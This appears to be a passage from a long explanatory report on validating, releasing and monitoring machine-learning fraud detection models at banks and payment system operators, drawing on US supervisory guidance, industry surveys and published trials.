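A staged release lets the bank observe some of these reactions. The new model might decide payments for 1% of customers, then 5%, 25% and finally everyone. If the bank assigns whole customers to a model instead of single payments, the same model decides every attempt when a thief keeps retrying a stolen card.

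When the new model handles 1% of the medium-sized bank's payments, it processes about 100,000 a month, of which about 50 are fraudulent. If it approved all 50 fraudulent payments, the bank would lose about $20,000 a month more than under the current model, assuming $500 per fraud. The bank can limit the loss further by keeping its fixed ceilings on payment amounts.

Fraud reports arrive too late to give early warning of a problem, so the bank's criteria for stopping the release should include measures it can check within minutes or days, such as response times, missing scores, complaints and the number of payments flagged. The new model is expected to flag about eight payments a day in the 1% group. If flags were independent, 20 or more in a day would happen by chance only about once a decade. The software could therefore return the group to the current model when the count reaches 20, unless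 flags have also jumped among the other customers, which would suggest an attack.

Analysts' decisions are another early sign of how well a new model is working. In SR 11-7, the OCC and the Federal Reserve advised banks to track how often staff override a model's output, and said that a high rate often means the model needs revision. About 83% of the payments that the current model flags are legitimate. If analysts find that 95% of the payments flagged by the new model are legitimate, the new model is probably performing worse than it did in the tests.

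A 1% group is too small to show whether the new model reduces fraud losses, because the current model would miss about ten frauds a month in it and the new one about nine. Even if the bank randomly assigned half its customers to each model, it would expect 500 missed frauds a month under the current model and 450 under the new one. That difference is only 1.6 times its standard error, compared with 4.5 for the four-week parallel run, in which both models scored the same payments. The split would have to run for almost eight months to provide equally strong evidence.

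A randomised comparison includes many of the reactions that a parallel run leaves out. The bank also doesn't need to know whether blocked payments were fraudulent, since it only has to compare the fraud that got through. But the comparison can overstate the new model's benefit, because a thief whom the new model blocks may succeed with a card from the other group, which adds to the losses under the current model. Thieves lose that easy alternative once the new model covers everyone.

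### Two trials at Ant International

From 8 June to 14 October 2026, Ant International randomly assigned about 28 million payments, 30% of those on its platform, to three models. Han and colleagues, who describe the trial, developed the newest model. For small merchants, the trial had two phases. In the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments, because a blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback. From 3 August, each model made real decisions and could intervene in 0.5% of its payments. The chargeback rate is the disputed amount as a share of the total value of successful payments.

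| Model | Fraud caught in the scoring phase | Chargeback rate in the live phase, compared with boosted trees | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 7.4% | – | – |
| Neural network for tabular data | 16.5% | 12.7% lower | 2.6% to 22.8% |
| New model, which reads payment histories | 29.8% | 28.3% lower | 10.7% to 42.4% |

The scoring phase predicted the live results quite well. The boosted trees would have let through 92.6% of the fraud and the new model 70.2%, so switching should reduce successful fraud by about 24%. The actual reduction in chargebacks was 28%. For the other neural network, the same calculation gives 10%, and the actual reduction was 13%. The match may be partly luck, because the ranges are wide and the first phase counted frauds while the second measured money. Still, it suggests that reactions to the new decisions did not cancel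 out the improvement, at least in the first ten weeks.

In earlier tests on past payments, the new model's recall for small merchants was 14%, about half of what it achieved in the scoring phase. The two sets of payments came from different periods, which may explain part of the gap.

Across all the businesses in the trial, the new model's chargeback rate was 38% lower than the boosted trees', a reduction well above the company's business threshold of 4%. Some of the evidence was incomplete because the results include reports only up to 25 October, 11 days after the latest payments. This cut-off affects every model, but it would favour one that mainly missed frauds that are reported slowly. The company also monitored wrongly declined payments during the trial, but the published results are about fraud losses.

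*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller gain at the same company. Its system, PaySeqGen, infers fraudsters' strategies from past payments and generates artificial examples to help train existing detectors. In a 30-day A/B test on two live detectors, the extra examples helped find 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented another $9,738 in losses, while the share of payments screened stayed at 2%. That is about $25 per additional fraudulent payment found, or $325 a day for the part of the business tested. A bank would have to weigh this gain against the cost of validating and maintaining another component.

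### Rollback and failure

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends full deployment only after the operator has tested both monitoring and rollback (returning to the previous system). A bank can roll back quickly only if the old model is still running and receiving all its inputs. One way to ensure this is blue-green deployment, in which the bank keeps two identical production environments and can switch between them. It can practise the switch on the 1% group, where a mistake would affect few customers.

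Rollback does not reverse what the new model has already done. Instant transfers it approved are final, and accounts it froze stay frozen until someone releases them. Its decisions may also have influenced the labels for the next model. The bank therefore needs a list of the affected payments and accounts so staff can review them.

The bank must also decide what happens if the model doesn't return a result in time. It can let payments through (failing open) or stop them (failing closed). The medium-sized bank handles about 13,900 payments an hour, including about seven frauds. If a fraud costs $500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $10, failing open for an hour costs about $3,500 and failing closed costs about $139,000. Failing open is cheaper unless fraud rises to about 40 times its normal level, which could happen if thieves notice the failure or cause it.

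When the model fails, it is usually better for the bank to stop some payments and let the rest through. If 0.05% of payments are fraudulent and the bank would lose the full amount, the same costs justify stopping only payments above about $20,000. If 0.5% of instant transfers to new payees are fraudulent, the limit for those falls to about $2,000. The bank can also use simple rules or the old model during the failure. In the European Union, such a backup will matter more if the new Payment Services Regulation becomes law, because a bank that cannot prove it monitored a fraudulent payment would have to refund the customer.

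## Independent validation, approval and models bought from vendors

A fraud model's developers usually run most of its tests. They have spent months on the model and may have promised their managers lower losses, so they are not the best people to decide whether the results are good enough. Banks therefore have other people examine the model and its tests before approving it.

### Effective challenge

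Effective challenge is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called it a guiding principle and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies ask for expertise, independence and organisational standing. Expertise and standing are much the same as competence and influence, so the main change is that independence has replaced incentives.

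The older guidance, SR 11-7, set a broader condition. It treated separating validators from developers as one way to get the incentives right, along with pay tied to the quality of validations and a culture that encourages questions. A validator who has nothing to do with the developers may still have a reason to pass a weak model, for instance if the bank pays a bonus for every validation finished on time. The agencies no longer mention pay, although they still warn of misaligned incentives between development and validation groups. They also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff, so a small bank could ask a capable analyst from another team to validate its fraud model without setting up a separate department.

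SR 11-7 suggested looking for evidence of validators' influence in a pattern of cases where validation had changed a model or its use. A job title does not prove influence. If a team has validated 40 models and none changed as a result, either the developers are exceptionally good or the validators are being ignored.

Deloitte surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa for *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), and its findings on the standing of model risk management were mixed. The head of model risk management reports directly to the chief risk officer at 44% of the banks, and one level below at another 40%. But at 52%, the model's owner, who has to get the validators' findings fixed, usually comes from the development team.

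Expertise in financial crime is scarcer. Only 40% of respondents had dedicated staff with the knowledge to validate financial crime models, even though banks validated an average of 8.9 fraud models each. Yet only 17% listed limited expertise as a significant problem, while 57% listed the difficulty of measuring performance. Banks without specialists may be coping well, or they may not notice problems that a specialist would find. Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management* lists "invisible detection failures" among the main challenges, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

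### Developers, validators and auditors

The choice of threshold shows how developers, validators and internal auditors divide the work. Developers calculate the costs at many thresholds and propose the cheapest. Validators check whether the proposal still makes sense under other assumptions about costs. Internal auditors check that the validators finished before the release, that someone acted on their findings and that the bank's inventory describes the model correctly, but they do not redo the calculation.

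These roles can partly overlap. SR 11-7 let developers do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. Auditors who had helped validate models were not supposed to assess the bank's model risk management afterwards, because they would be assessing their own work. SR 26-2 describes internal audit's role only for banks that include it in model risk management, so it is less clear that every bank should.

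The fraud department uses the model every day and also has useful criticisms, but they tend to be one-sided. SR 11-7 warned that users rarely challenge results that benefit them. A department judged on fraud losses will soon complain about missed fraud, but it may say little about honest customers whose payments the model blocks.

A bank can also hire an outside firm to validate a model, but SR 11-7 called for someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the firm's results.

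### What a validation report contains

According to SR 11-7, an effective validation report has a clear summary and states the model's purpose, the results, the major limitations and the key assumptions. It also states which aspects of the model the validators reviewed and whether the model needs adjustments or extra controls. SR 26-2 has no comparable list. Deloitte's 2023 briefing on fraud models adds that a bank's documents should name the fraud schemes the model is meant to catch, taken from the bank's register of fraud risks. Managers can then see which schemes no model covers.

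A report on a card-payment model at the medium-sized bank might contain entries like these:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Blocks suspicious card payments by personal customers. The bank should not use it for instant transfers. |
| Labels | Most come from chargebacks, so the model has learned little about scams in which customers send the money themselves. |
| Inputs | One input, the recent fraud rate, relies on reports that arrive weeks after the payment. The developers must remove it and retrain the model. |
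| Results | The validators reran the tests and confirmed a recall of 80% and a precision of 17%. Recall is only 45% for customers who joined in the past three months. |
| Threshold | The proposal is the cheapest if a false positive costs $10, but a higher threshold is cheaper at $50. |
| Live system | The model answers 99.9% of requests in time. The old model scores the rest. |
| Open findings | Each has a severity, a person responsible and a deadline. |

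### Approve, approve with limits or reject

The committee or manager who receives the report can approve the model, approve it with limits or reject it. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC said a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it "only under very tight constraints", until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model.

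The committee should treat each fault in the example differently. The late fraud rate makes the test results unreliable, so the committee should refuse approval until the developers have retrained and retested the model. If the corrected model is still weak on new customers, the committee can approve it with a limit, such as using the old model for those customers' payments. If someone proposed the same model for instant transfers, the committee should reject it for that use, because adjusting the threshold cannot correct for scams missing from its labels.

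SR 26-2 no longer tells banks when to reject a model. It says only that validation clarifies appropriate use and whether a model may need corrective action. SR 11-7 also called for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, but SR 26-2 does not repeat this. A bank should therefore write down who can stop a release, preferably before one is awaiting approval.

### Use before validation is complete

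SR 26-2 says that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". It allows exceptions, for example when the bank has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

SR 11-7 allowed exceptions too, mainly where a bank lacked the data for a test. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions, subject to controls such as a timeline for finishing the validation. SR 26-2 does not mention a timeline, so a bank that wants an exception to be temporary has to set its own.

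Suppose criminals start calling the medium-sized bank's customers and posing as its fraud department. Developers build a model for this scam in five days, and validators spend a sixth day checking its inputs and the most obvious ways it could fail. The bank might then release it under these limits:

- It can hold instant transfers above $1,000 to new payees while staff call the customer, but it cannot freeze an account.
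- It can hold at most 200 transfers a day, which is as many as staff can handle.
- Validators review a sample of the holds every day.
- The permission expires after 30 days unless the validation is complete.

Bank of America's hurried filter for unemployment-benefit cards showed why the ban on freezing accounts is the most important limit. With the daily cap, even a useless model could delay at most 6,000 transfers before the permission expires.

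### When a retrained model is a new model

SR 11-7 called for banks to validate any material change to a model, and all redevelopment, before use. Smaller adjustments still needed an independent review. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 defines a material change, so each bank has to decide when retraining counts as one.

A bank can decide whether to treat a changed model as new by checking how much of the evidence from the last validation still applies. If developers add three months of payments to the training data and keep the same inputs, labels and method, most of the design review still applies, though they need to measure the model's performance again. If they add a new data source, change the definition of fraud or extend the model to instant transfers, the bank should treat it as a new model because much of the old evidence no longer applies.

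Fully revalidating every version is the most thorough approach, but hardly possible for a model that the bank retrains monthly. Zanders, a consultancy, reports that one validation in financial crime prevention can take two people six to eight weeks. At seven weeks each, twelve validations a year would take 168 person-weeks, or three or four full-time validators. Each version would also be out of date before its validation was finished.

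Validators can instead approve limits in advance on how a model may change. For example, they might allow monthly retraining on new payments as long as the inputs and method stay the same, recall falls by no more than two percentage points, and the model flags between 0.15% and 0.25% of payments. A version outside those limits would need a new review. This is much faster, but validators can only set limits on the changes they think of.

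Automatic tests can enforce the limits at each retraining. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) describes four kinds that would suit a fraud model:

- Regression testing runs the new version on past payments with known outcomes and flags departures from earlier results.
- Unit testing uses chosen cases with an expected answer, such as a large transfer from a new device minutes after a password reset.
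- Fuzz testing feeds in invalid or hostile data, such as a negative amount or a missing country code.
- Continuous evaluation runs earlier versions on the latest payments and flags scores that differ from those of the current version.

Small changes that each pass the tests can add up. If each monthly version is allowed to flag 5% more legitimate payments than the one before, the number flagged could rise by 80% in a year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). The tests should therefore also compare each version with the last one that people fully validated. Tests also cannot reveal an error that appears in both the training and test data, such as wrong labels from a software agent that closes real fraud alerts as harmless.

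Approved limits with automatic tests are probably best for routine retraining, with full revalidation for larger changes and at regular intervals. American supervisors seem willing to accept this. The OCC (2025) said it would not criticise a community bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validation if the bank had chosen them reasonably. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's newer framework for examiners lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to how quickly a system changes.

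### Does validation before use raise fraud losses?

The main argument against validating fraud models before use has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fraud patterns change within days.
2. Validation takes weeks or months.
3. The bank cannot respond to a new pattern until validation is finished.
4. The fraud that gets through during the wait costs more than the faults that validation would prevent.
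5. Validation before use therefore raises losses.

The Bank Policy Institute (2025), a lobby group for large banks, made this case more generally in a letter to the federal agencies. It argued that banks need flexible rules because fraud threats change so fast, and that examiners should judge banks by outcomes rather than procedures. It gave no figures on how long validation takes.

Fraud can surge within a week, as it did in *SR-Fraud*. When a scam is that new, label delay is often a bigger obstacle to retraining than validation, so removing validation would not necessarily let a bank retrain its model within days. Some models, such as the boosted trees in Uddin's test, also still perform well on later payments.

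There is little good evidence on how long validation takes. Zanders' figure of six to eight weeks comes from an article on whether generative AI could speed up the work, so the firm has some reason to emphasise the delay. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* mentions timelines of up to 18 months, but these are for deploying analytics in general, so they are weak evidence of how long validation alone takes.

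The time a model waits for validation may matter as much as the time it takes to validate. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain of using scarce validation staff on models of limited importance. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that the number of validations at the European banks it surveyed rose by more than 10% in a year. A bank could shorten the queue for fraud models by doing less work on less important models.

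Automation might also shorten validation. McKinsey estimates that it can cut the time by 30% to 50%, which would reduce seven weeks to between three and a half and five. But McKinsey advises banks on such projects, and 36% of the banks in Deloitte's survey said automation had made no difference to the efficiency of their validation. The second premise is therefore reasonable for a new model, but not for a small change within limits that validators have already approved.

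A bank can usually respond to new fraud while a model is being validated. It can write a rule on the first day, lower the threshold for payments to new payees, or release a model early under the exception for urgent need. Validators can also work while other tests are under way. The medium-sized bank's four-week parallel run takes 118 days including the wait for fraud reports, so a seven-week validation fits inside it without delaying the release. Some banks' own policies do prevent them from responding in time, as with the bankers who told the American Bankers Association that they had delayed or abandoned changes. A clear definition of a material change would help these banks more than abolishing validation would.

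Whether the fraud missed during a delay costs more than an undetected fault depends largely on how long the fault would last. In the parallel run, the medium-sized bank's new model caught 25 more frauds a week than the old one. At $500 per fraud, a seven-week delay costs $87,500. If an undetected fault made the new model flag 1% of legitimate payments instead of 0.2%, it would add about 2,700 false positives a day, which at $10 each would cost about $27,000 a day.

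| Time until the bank notices the fault | Cost of the fault | Chance of preventing it at which validation breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $27,000 | Never |
| 1 week | $187,000 | 47% |
| 1 month | $800,000 | 11% |

A bank with good monitoring would notice this fault within a day, so validators should not hold up a model for seven weeks to look for it. But many faults are much harder to notice. If wrong labels in the training data have led the model to treat a type of scam as safe, the number of flagged payments will look normal and losses may build up for months.

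There is little public evidence on how often validators find such faults in fraud models. In a survey by RMA, an association of bank risk managers, almost 90% of respondents had found problems through formal model reviews, although 58% said this happened less than half of the time. The reviews covered many kinds of models, and finding a problem does not show how much money it would have cost. Still, reviews find problems often enough that skipping the validation of a new model would be a considerable risk. The speed argument is convincing for routine retraining and emergency measures, but it does not justify releasing a wholly new model without validation that could run alongside other tests.

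### Validating a score without the code

Many banks buy fraud scores from a card network, a payment processor or a software firm. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that the seller may withhold the code, data and methodology. They say that the principles of model risk management still apply and that either the bank or an outside party can validate the product.

The bank can begin with the vendor's documents. SR 11-7 advised banks to require test results, evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, and a clear account of its limitations. For a fraud score, the most useful details are what the vendor counted as fraud, which countries and types of payment the training data came from, and when that data ended. A score trained mostly on online purchases may work badly for a bank whose customers mainly pay in shops.

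The bank then has to test the score on its own payments. It should use only payments made after the vendor's training data ended, or record live scores and wait for the fraud reports. If the vendor is a card network, it already has the bank's older payments and the fraud reports on them, so its current model may have learned from those cases. If the bank sent it last year's payments and compared the scores with the frauds now known, the results could look far better than the score's live performance.

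Testers need to check whether the vendor's scores are calibrated before the bank uses them to set a threshold. If the vendor provides a test system, the bank can submit pairs of invented payments that differ in one detail, such as whether the device is new, and see how the score changes.

A bank can measure how much a vendor's model adds by comparing it with a benchmark model. Suppose the medium-sized bank builds a simple model from its own data and sets both thresholds so that each model flags the same number of payments. The vendor's model catches 3,800 of the month's 5,000 frauds and the simple model catches 3,000, including 2,700 that both catch. The vendor's model therefore catches 1,100 frauds that the simple model misses, which may well justify the price. The simple model catches 300 that the vendor's model misses, perhaps because it uses information that only the bank has, such as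 a customer's change of phone number the day before. Using both would catch 4,100 frauds but would also flag more legitimate payments.

A vendor can change its model after the bank has validated it. The contract should require notice of new versions, a description of the changes and, ideally, a period in which the bank receives both the old and new scores. Without notice, the bank has to look for signs of a change. If it normally flags about 800 payments a day and the flags are independent, the daily count should have a standard deviation of about 28, so a sudden rise to 1,000 would be a clear warning. But a new version could flag the same number of payments from different customers. If the vendor's test system runs the live version, the bank could detect this by submitting the same test payments every week and comparing the scores.

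A bank is responsible for a model's results even if a vendor built it. On 11 September 2026, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers to replace their 2023 guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the proposal is non-binding and open for comment until 16 December.

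Small banks may have little power to demand documents or notice from vendors. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) also announced a statement on community banks and their core service providers, the companies that run a bank's main account systems. Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that the regulators said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on suppliers. A bank that gets its fraud score from its core provider would find it hard to obtain a missing test report by threatening to leave.

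### The vendors' case for testing over disclosure

Google sells machine-learning tools to banks, so it has an interest in how much vendors must disclose. In its paper on models that detect fraud, money laundering and other financial crime, Google argues that banks should judge whether such a model is sound mainly through extensive and continuing tests of its results. An explanation of one score may help an analyst, but it does not prove that the model as a whole works.

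Google's paper calls the disclosure of code and other proprietary details "unnecessary and unhelpful" for judging whether a model is good enough. It argues that forced disclosure would discourage vendors from selling their best technology to banks, and that banks should instead receive the documents they need to use and validate the model and to understand its design. Google also asks regulators to encourage gradual releases and circuit breakers, and to treat compliance with recognised industry standards as presumptive evidence that a bank has followed the regulators' guidance.

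Google is largely right about code, since a validator would learn less from the complete code of a model with 200 trees than from a good test on the bank's own payments. Its argument is less convincing for inputs. Google's paper also lists feature-level data (data on individual inputs) among the details that may be critical proprietary information, but a bank that sees only the final score cannot spot a leaking input like the one *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* found. The bank's tests may then look excellent until the model goes live. One compromise is to let an independent specialist examine the inputs and training data under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to the bank.

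The paper also suggests that fraud models need much less documentation than credit models because they are less likely to break consumer protection law. This underestimates the harm a frozen account can do. The paper's legal basis was SR 11-7 and the OCC's handbook booklet, both of which the OCC (2026) has since rescinded. SR 26-2 is closer to Google's position in one respect, because it accepts benchmarking as an alternative when reviewing the model's theory is impractical.

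Visa similarly urged regulators to focus on the outcomes of AI models instead of prescribing a process, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators’ Call Spurs Wide-Ranging Comments on Payments Fraud*. Visa also said that its Advanced Authorization tool prevents an estimated $30 billion in fraud a year. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because it is rarely clear whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Regulators who want to judge vendors by outcomes would therefore still need to examine part of the process, namely how the vendor estimated those outcomes.

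### When many banks rely on one supplier

A shared model can learn from more examples of fraud than a small bank could ever collect by itself, and a network that detects a card stolen from one bank's customer can warn other banks within minutes. But a fault in the model affects all its users at once, and a thief who finds a weakness can exploit it at every bank that relies on the model's scores.

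Suppose 50 banks each have a model with a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the banks use separate models and the failures are independent, about one bank a year will be hit, and the other banks and their customers will hardly notice. If all 50 use one supplier's model with the same 2% chance, the average is still one failure a year, but all 50 banks are hit together about once every 50 years. Millions of customers might then be unable to pay on the same afternoon, with no other bank's card to fall back on.

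Each bank's validation can miss this danger, because the shared model may be the best choice for every one of them. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider faults that could affect several of their own models together, but it does not cover the combined effect of many banks choosing the same supplier. Only an authority with information from many banks could measure that effect, for instance by collecting the names of each bank's fraud-score suppliers.

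A bank can still reduce its dependence on the vendor. SR 11-7 advised contingency plans for losing a vendor's model, and this advice remains sound although SR 26-2 does not repeat it. The medium-sized bank could use the simple model it built as a benchmark as its backup. That model catches 3,000 frauds a month, compared with 3,800 with the vendor's score, so at $500 per fraud, a full day without the score would cost about $13,000 in extra fraud. That loss is tolerable, provided the bank has kept the backup running and practised switching to it.

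## Anomaly detection inside central payment systems

Every large bank in a country depends on the country's high-value payment system to settle large payments with other banks. Examples are Fedwire in the United States, CHAPS in the United Kingdom and Lynx in Canada. The system's operator, often the central bank, sees payments between all the banks, while each bank sees only its own, so the operator could notice an attack spread across several banks. Before relying on a detector to do this, the operator needs evidence that the detector works, and such evidence is much scarcer than in retail fraud detection.

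### Large sums and hardly any known attacks

Lynx's predecessor, the Large Value Transfer System (LVTS), settled about 35,000 payments a day worth C$135 billion in total, as Desai, Kosse and Sharples report in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2024). The average payment was almost C$4 million. The medium-sized retail bank in the earlier examples handles nearly ten times as many payments a day and learns of thousands of frauds a month, but the operator of a high-value system may have no confirmed attacks in its records.

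In the best-known attack, in February 2016, thieves broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 instructions to move nearly $1 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five went through, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. Operators also want to detect outages, in which a bank suddenly cannot send or receive payments.

High-value payment systems usually settle each payment individually and immediately, and settlement is final, as it is for instant transfers. An operator that discovers a theft afterwards can only ask the receiving bank for help.

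Honest banks also often behave unusually. They send fewer payments on regional holidays and more at the end of a quarter, and they may hold payments back until other banks have paid them.

### Rules for operators and for Swift

The main standard for payment system operators is the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (an international body of central banks) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, jointly known as CPMI-IOSCO, published it in 2012. They apply the principles to all systemically important payment systems, meaning those whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Guidance for banks, such as SR 26-2, was not written for payment system operators.

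The principles are an international benchmark, and each country decides how to enforce them. New Zealand, for example, has turned Principle 17 into its own standard, the RBNZ and FMA's *FMI Standard 17* (2024), which applies to the operators that its regulators designate.

Principle 17, on operational risk, requires operators to identify plausible sources of disruption and to test their systems and controls regularly and after significant changes. They should aim to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. The principle does not mention machine learning or require an overseer's approval before a change. An operator that installs a detector able to delay payments would still have to test it, because this is a significant change whatever technology the detector uses.

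In 2016 CPMI-IOSCO added guidance on cyberattacks. The guidance stresses the ability to monitor anomalous activity and recommends attack exercises by a "red team" that is independent of the function being tested.

National law can add a form of approval. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act requires a designated payment system to give its supervisor 60 days' notice of any change that could materially affect the system's risks, and the supervisor can object. Adding a detector that can stop payments would probably require notice, while adding one that only alerts staff might not.

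The messaging network Swift carries payment instructions for about 12,000 institutions but does not hold or settle their money. The Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* explains that the rules for banks and market infrastructures do not apply to Swift directly, because it is neither. The central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, have instead overseen it under a formal arrangement since 1997, led by the National Bank of Belgium. Their five expectations cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users, and none is specific to machine learning.

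Swift says the overseers rely mainly on "moral suasion", meaning persuasion backed by their standing rather than by legal orders. Belgium has since passed a law that gives its central bank stronger powers. In *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025), Vincent Versluys of the National Bank of Belgium expected the law to take effect in early 2026 and the bank to designate Swift as systemically important under it that year.

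The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) requires a systemically important messaging provider to get the National Bank's permission for strategic decisions, including any that may significantly affect its risk profile. If the National Bank does not respond within two months of receiving a complete file, the provider may go ahead. The provider also needs permission to outsource critical functions. Whether a new detector requires approval would therefore depend on what it can do and who runs it. Adopting a tool that could block messages between thousands of banks would be much more likely to count as a strategic decision than adopting one that sends warnings.

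### The Bank of Canada study

Desai and Sharples, of the Bank of Canada, and Kosse, of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), designed a two-layer detector for a payment system with no known attacks to train it on.

The first layer is a supervised classifier built from boosted decision trees. The researchers had no labels for attacks, so they trained it to predict whether a bank sent a payment in the morning or the afternoon, which is known for every payment. It uses the sender, the receiver, the amount, the banks' available funds and the time since various earlier payments. Payments it classifies correctly count as typical. The rest go to the second layer, an isolation forest, which scores how unusual each one is.

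Desai and colleagues trained the classifier on normal days between 2012 and 2021. To test it, they took 500 real payments, changed each amount to between C$5 billion and C$10 billion, and moved the time to within 1,000 seconds of the start of the morning or afternoon period. Such large payments are rare so early in a period. An altered payment counted as detected if the classifier got its period wrong.

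LVTS had two streams. In Tranche 1, mainly for very large payments, banks used their own collateral, and in Tranche 2 they shared a pool. The results were as follows, with a coin toss added for comparison:

| Classifier | Ordinary payments misclassified | Altered payments "detected" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Logistic regression, Tranche 1 | 32.2% | 66.4% |
| Random forest, Tranche 1 | 3.3% | 94.4% |
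| Boosted trees, Tranche 1 | 2.4% | 92.2% |
| Boosted trees, Tranche 2 | 14% | 96.4% |

The detection rate means little without the misclassification rate for ordinary payments in the next column, because a classifier that was always wrong would count as detecting every altered payment. The boosted trees have a higher detection rate on Tranche 2 than on Tranche 1, but they also misclassify almost six times as many ordinary payments there. On Lynx, which replaced LVTS in 2021, they detected 86.2% of altered payments and did only slightly better on normal days than on unusual ones.

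The researchers also tested a second classifier, which predicts whether a payment is for a client or between the banks themselves. A payment goes to the isolation forest if either classifier misclassifies it. This raised detection on Tranche 1 from 92% to 96%. But the second classifier misclassifies about 10% of ordinary payments, so the pair sends at least 1,000 of every 10,000 to the isolation forest, up from 240.

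The evidence for the isolation forest is weaker. Its average score for the altered payments was about twice that for the originals, but an average does not show how many altered payments would stand out. The scores can also be negative, so the ratio depends on where zero falls on the scale. Desai and colleagues did not choose a threshold for raising alerts, so the study has no detection rate or false-positive rate for the two layers together.

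The classifier may also be less accurate in live use. The researchers shuffled the payments before dividing them into training and test data, so the model could learn from payments made on the same days as those in the test. When they tested it on the Covid-19 period, which they had left out of the training data, it misclassified 46% of payments. They reasonably see this as proof that it can detect changes in behaviour, but an operator would have received a large number of alerts about banks that were only adapting to a crisis.

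### What the altered payments leave out

The 500 altered payments are much easier to spot than a real theft would probably be. A hand-written rule that flagged every payment of at least C$5 billion in the first 17 minutes of either period would catch all of them. The Bangladesh thieves requested an average of about $27 million per instruction, less than a hundredth of the smallest altered payment.

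Suppose thieves who control a bank's systems send 40 afternoon payments of C$25 million each to banks it often pays. The classifier would correctly predict "afternoon" for most of them and treat them as typical. If its error rate were the usual 2.4%, only about one of the 40 would reach the isolation forest, where it would look much like the ordinary payments around it.

When an outage stops a bank from sending payments, the detector cannot score them, but it may show that other banks are waiting longer than usual for money.

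The design was still reasonable, because Desai and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases to find out whether the model could detect outliers at all, and it could. The 92.2% detection rate is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But it applies to a kind of payment that the testers invented, so it does not show what share of attacks an operator would catch.

### Project Hertha

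*Project Hertha*, run jointly by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether the operator of a retail payment system could help banks find money laundering. It did not cover high-value systems. The team simulated a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks. It then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice.

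The simulated operator saw only each payment's time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers. Each bank saw everything about its own customers, including their cash withdrawals. In the main comparison, every model had to flag the riskiest 1% of accounts. The supervised models found these shares of the criminal accounts:

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
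|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Not in the training data | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The BIS Innovation Hub reports an overall gain of 12%, and 26% for new schemes. If 1,000 of every 100,000 accounts are criminal, the banks find about 440 of them on their own and 490 with the operator's help. They flag 1,000 accounts in both cases, so with the operator's help about 50 fewer honest customers are flagged. To get this gain, banks had to learn from past cases when to trust the operator's score. Using the bank's score or the operator's, whichever was higher, worked considerably less well.

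The 26% gain was on schemes left out of the training data, but these were not entirely new. One of the three types has the same basic network shape, a "stack", as a type used in training. The project designed all ten types itself, so the simulation may lack tricks that real criminals use.

Hertha provides a useful check on the Canadian study. Its best unsupervised model, also an isolation forest, found only 6% of criminal accounts, and over 90% of the accounts it flagged were legitimate. The operator's supervised model found 39% of criminal accounts. The two systems differ in many ways, but the difficulty of the test probably explains much of the contrast between the studies, because Hertha's criminals tried to blend in while the Canadian test payments were designed to stand out.

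Other operators have reported larger gains. In September 2025 Swift announced the results of experiments with 13 banks, in which a model learned from several banks' data without the banks sharing it. The model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data, but the experiments used ten million artificial transactions. Visa and Pay.UK, which runs Britain's instant payment system, tested a Visa tool on real bank transfers in the country. In 2024 Visa reported that the tool had found 54% of the frauds that had got past the banks' own checks. This is stronger evidence than Swift's because the frauds were real, though Visa sells the tool. The result comes from retail payments, where banks have plenty of confirmed cases, so it provides little evidence about detecting a rare attack on a high-value system.

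### Harder tests for a detector

An operator can learn more from invented anomalies by making them gradually less obvious. It could insert payments of C$5 billion, C$500 million, C$50 million and C$5 million at various times of day, and record the size below which the detector no longer flags them. Managers would then at least know which thefts they should not expect the detector to catch.

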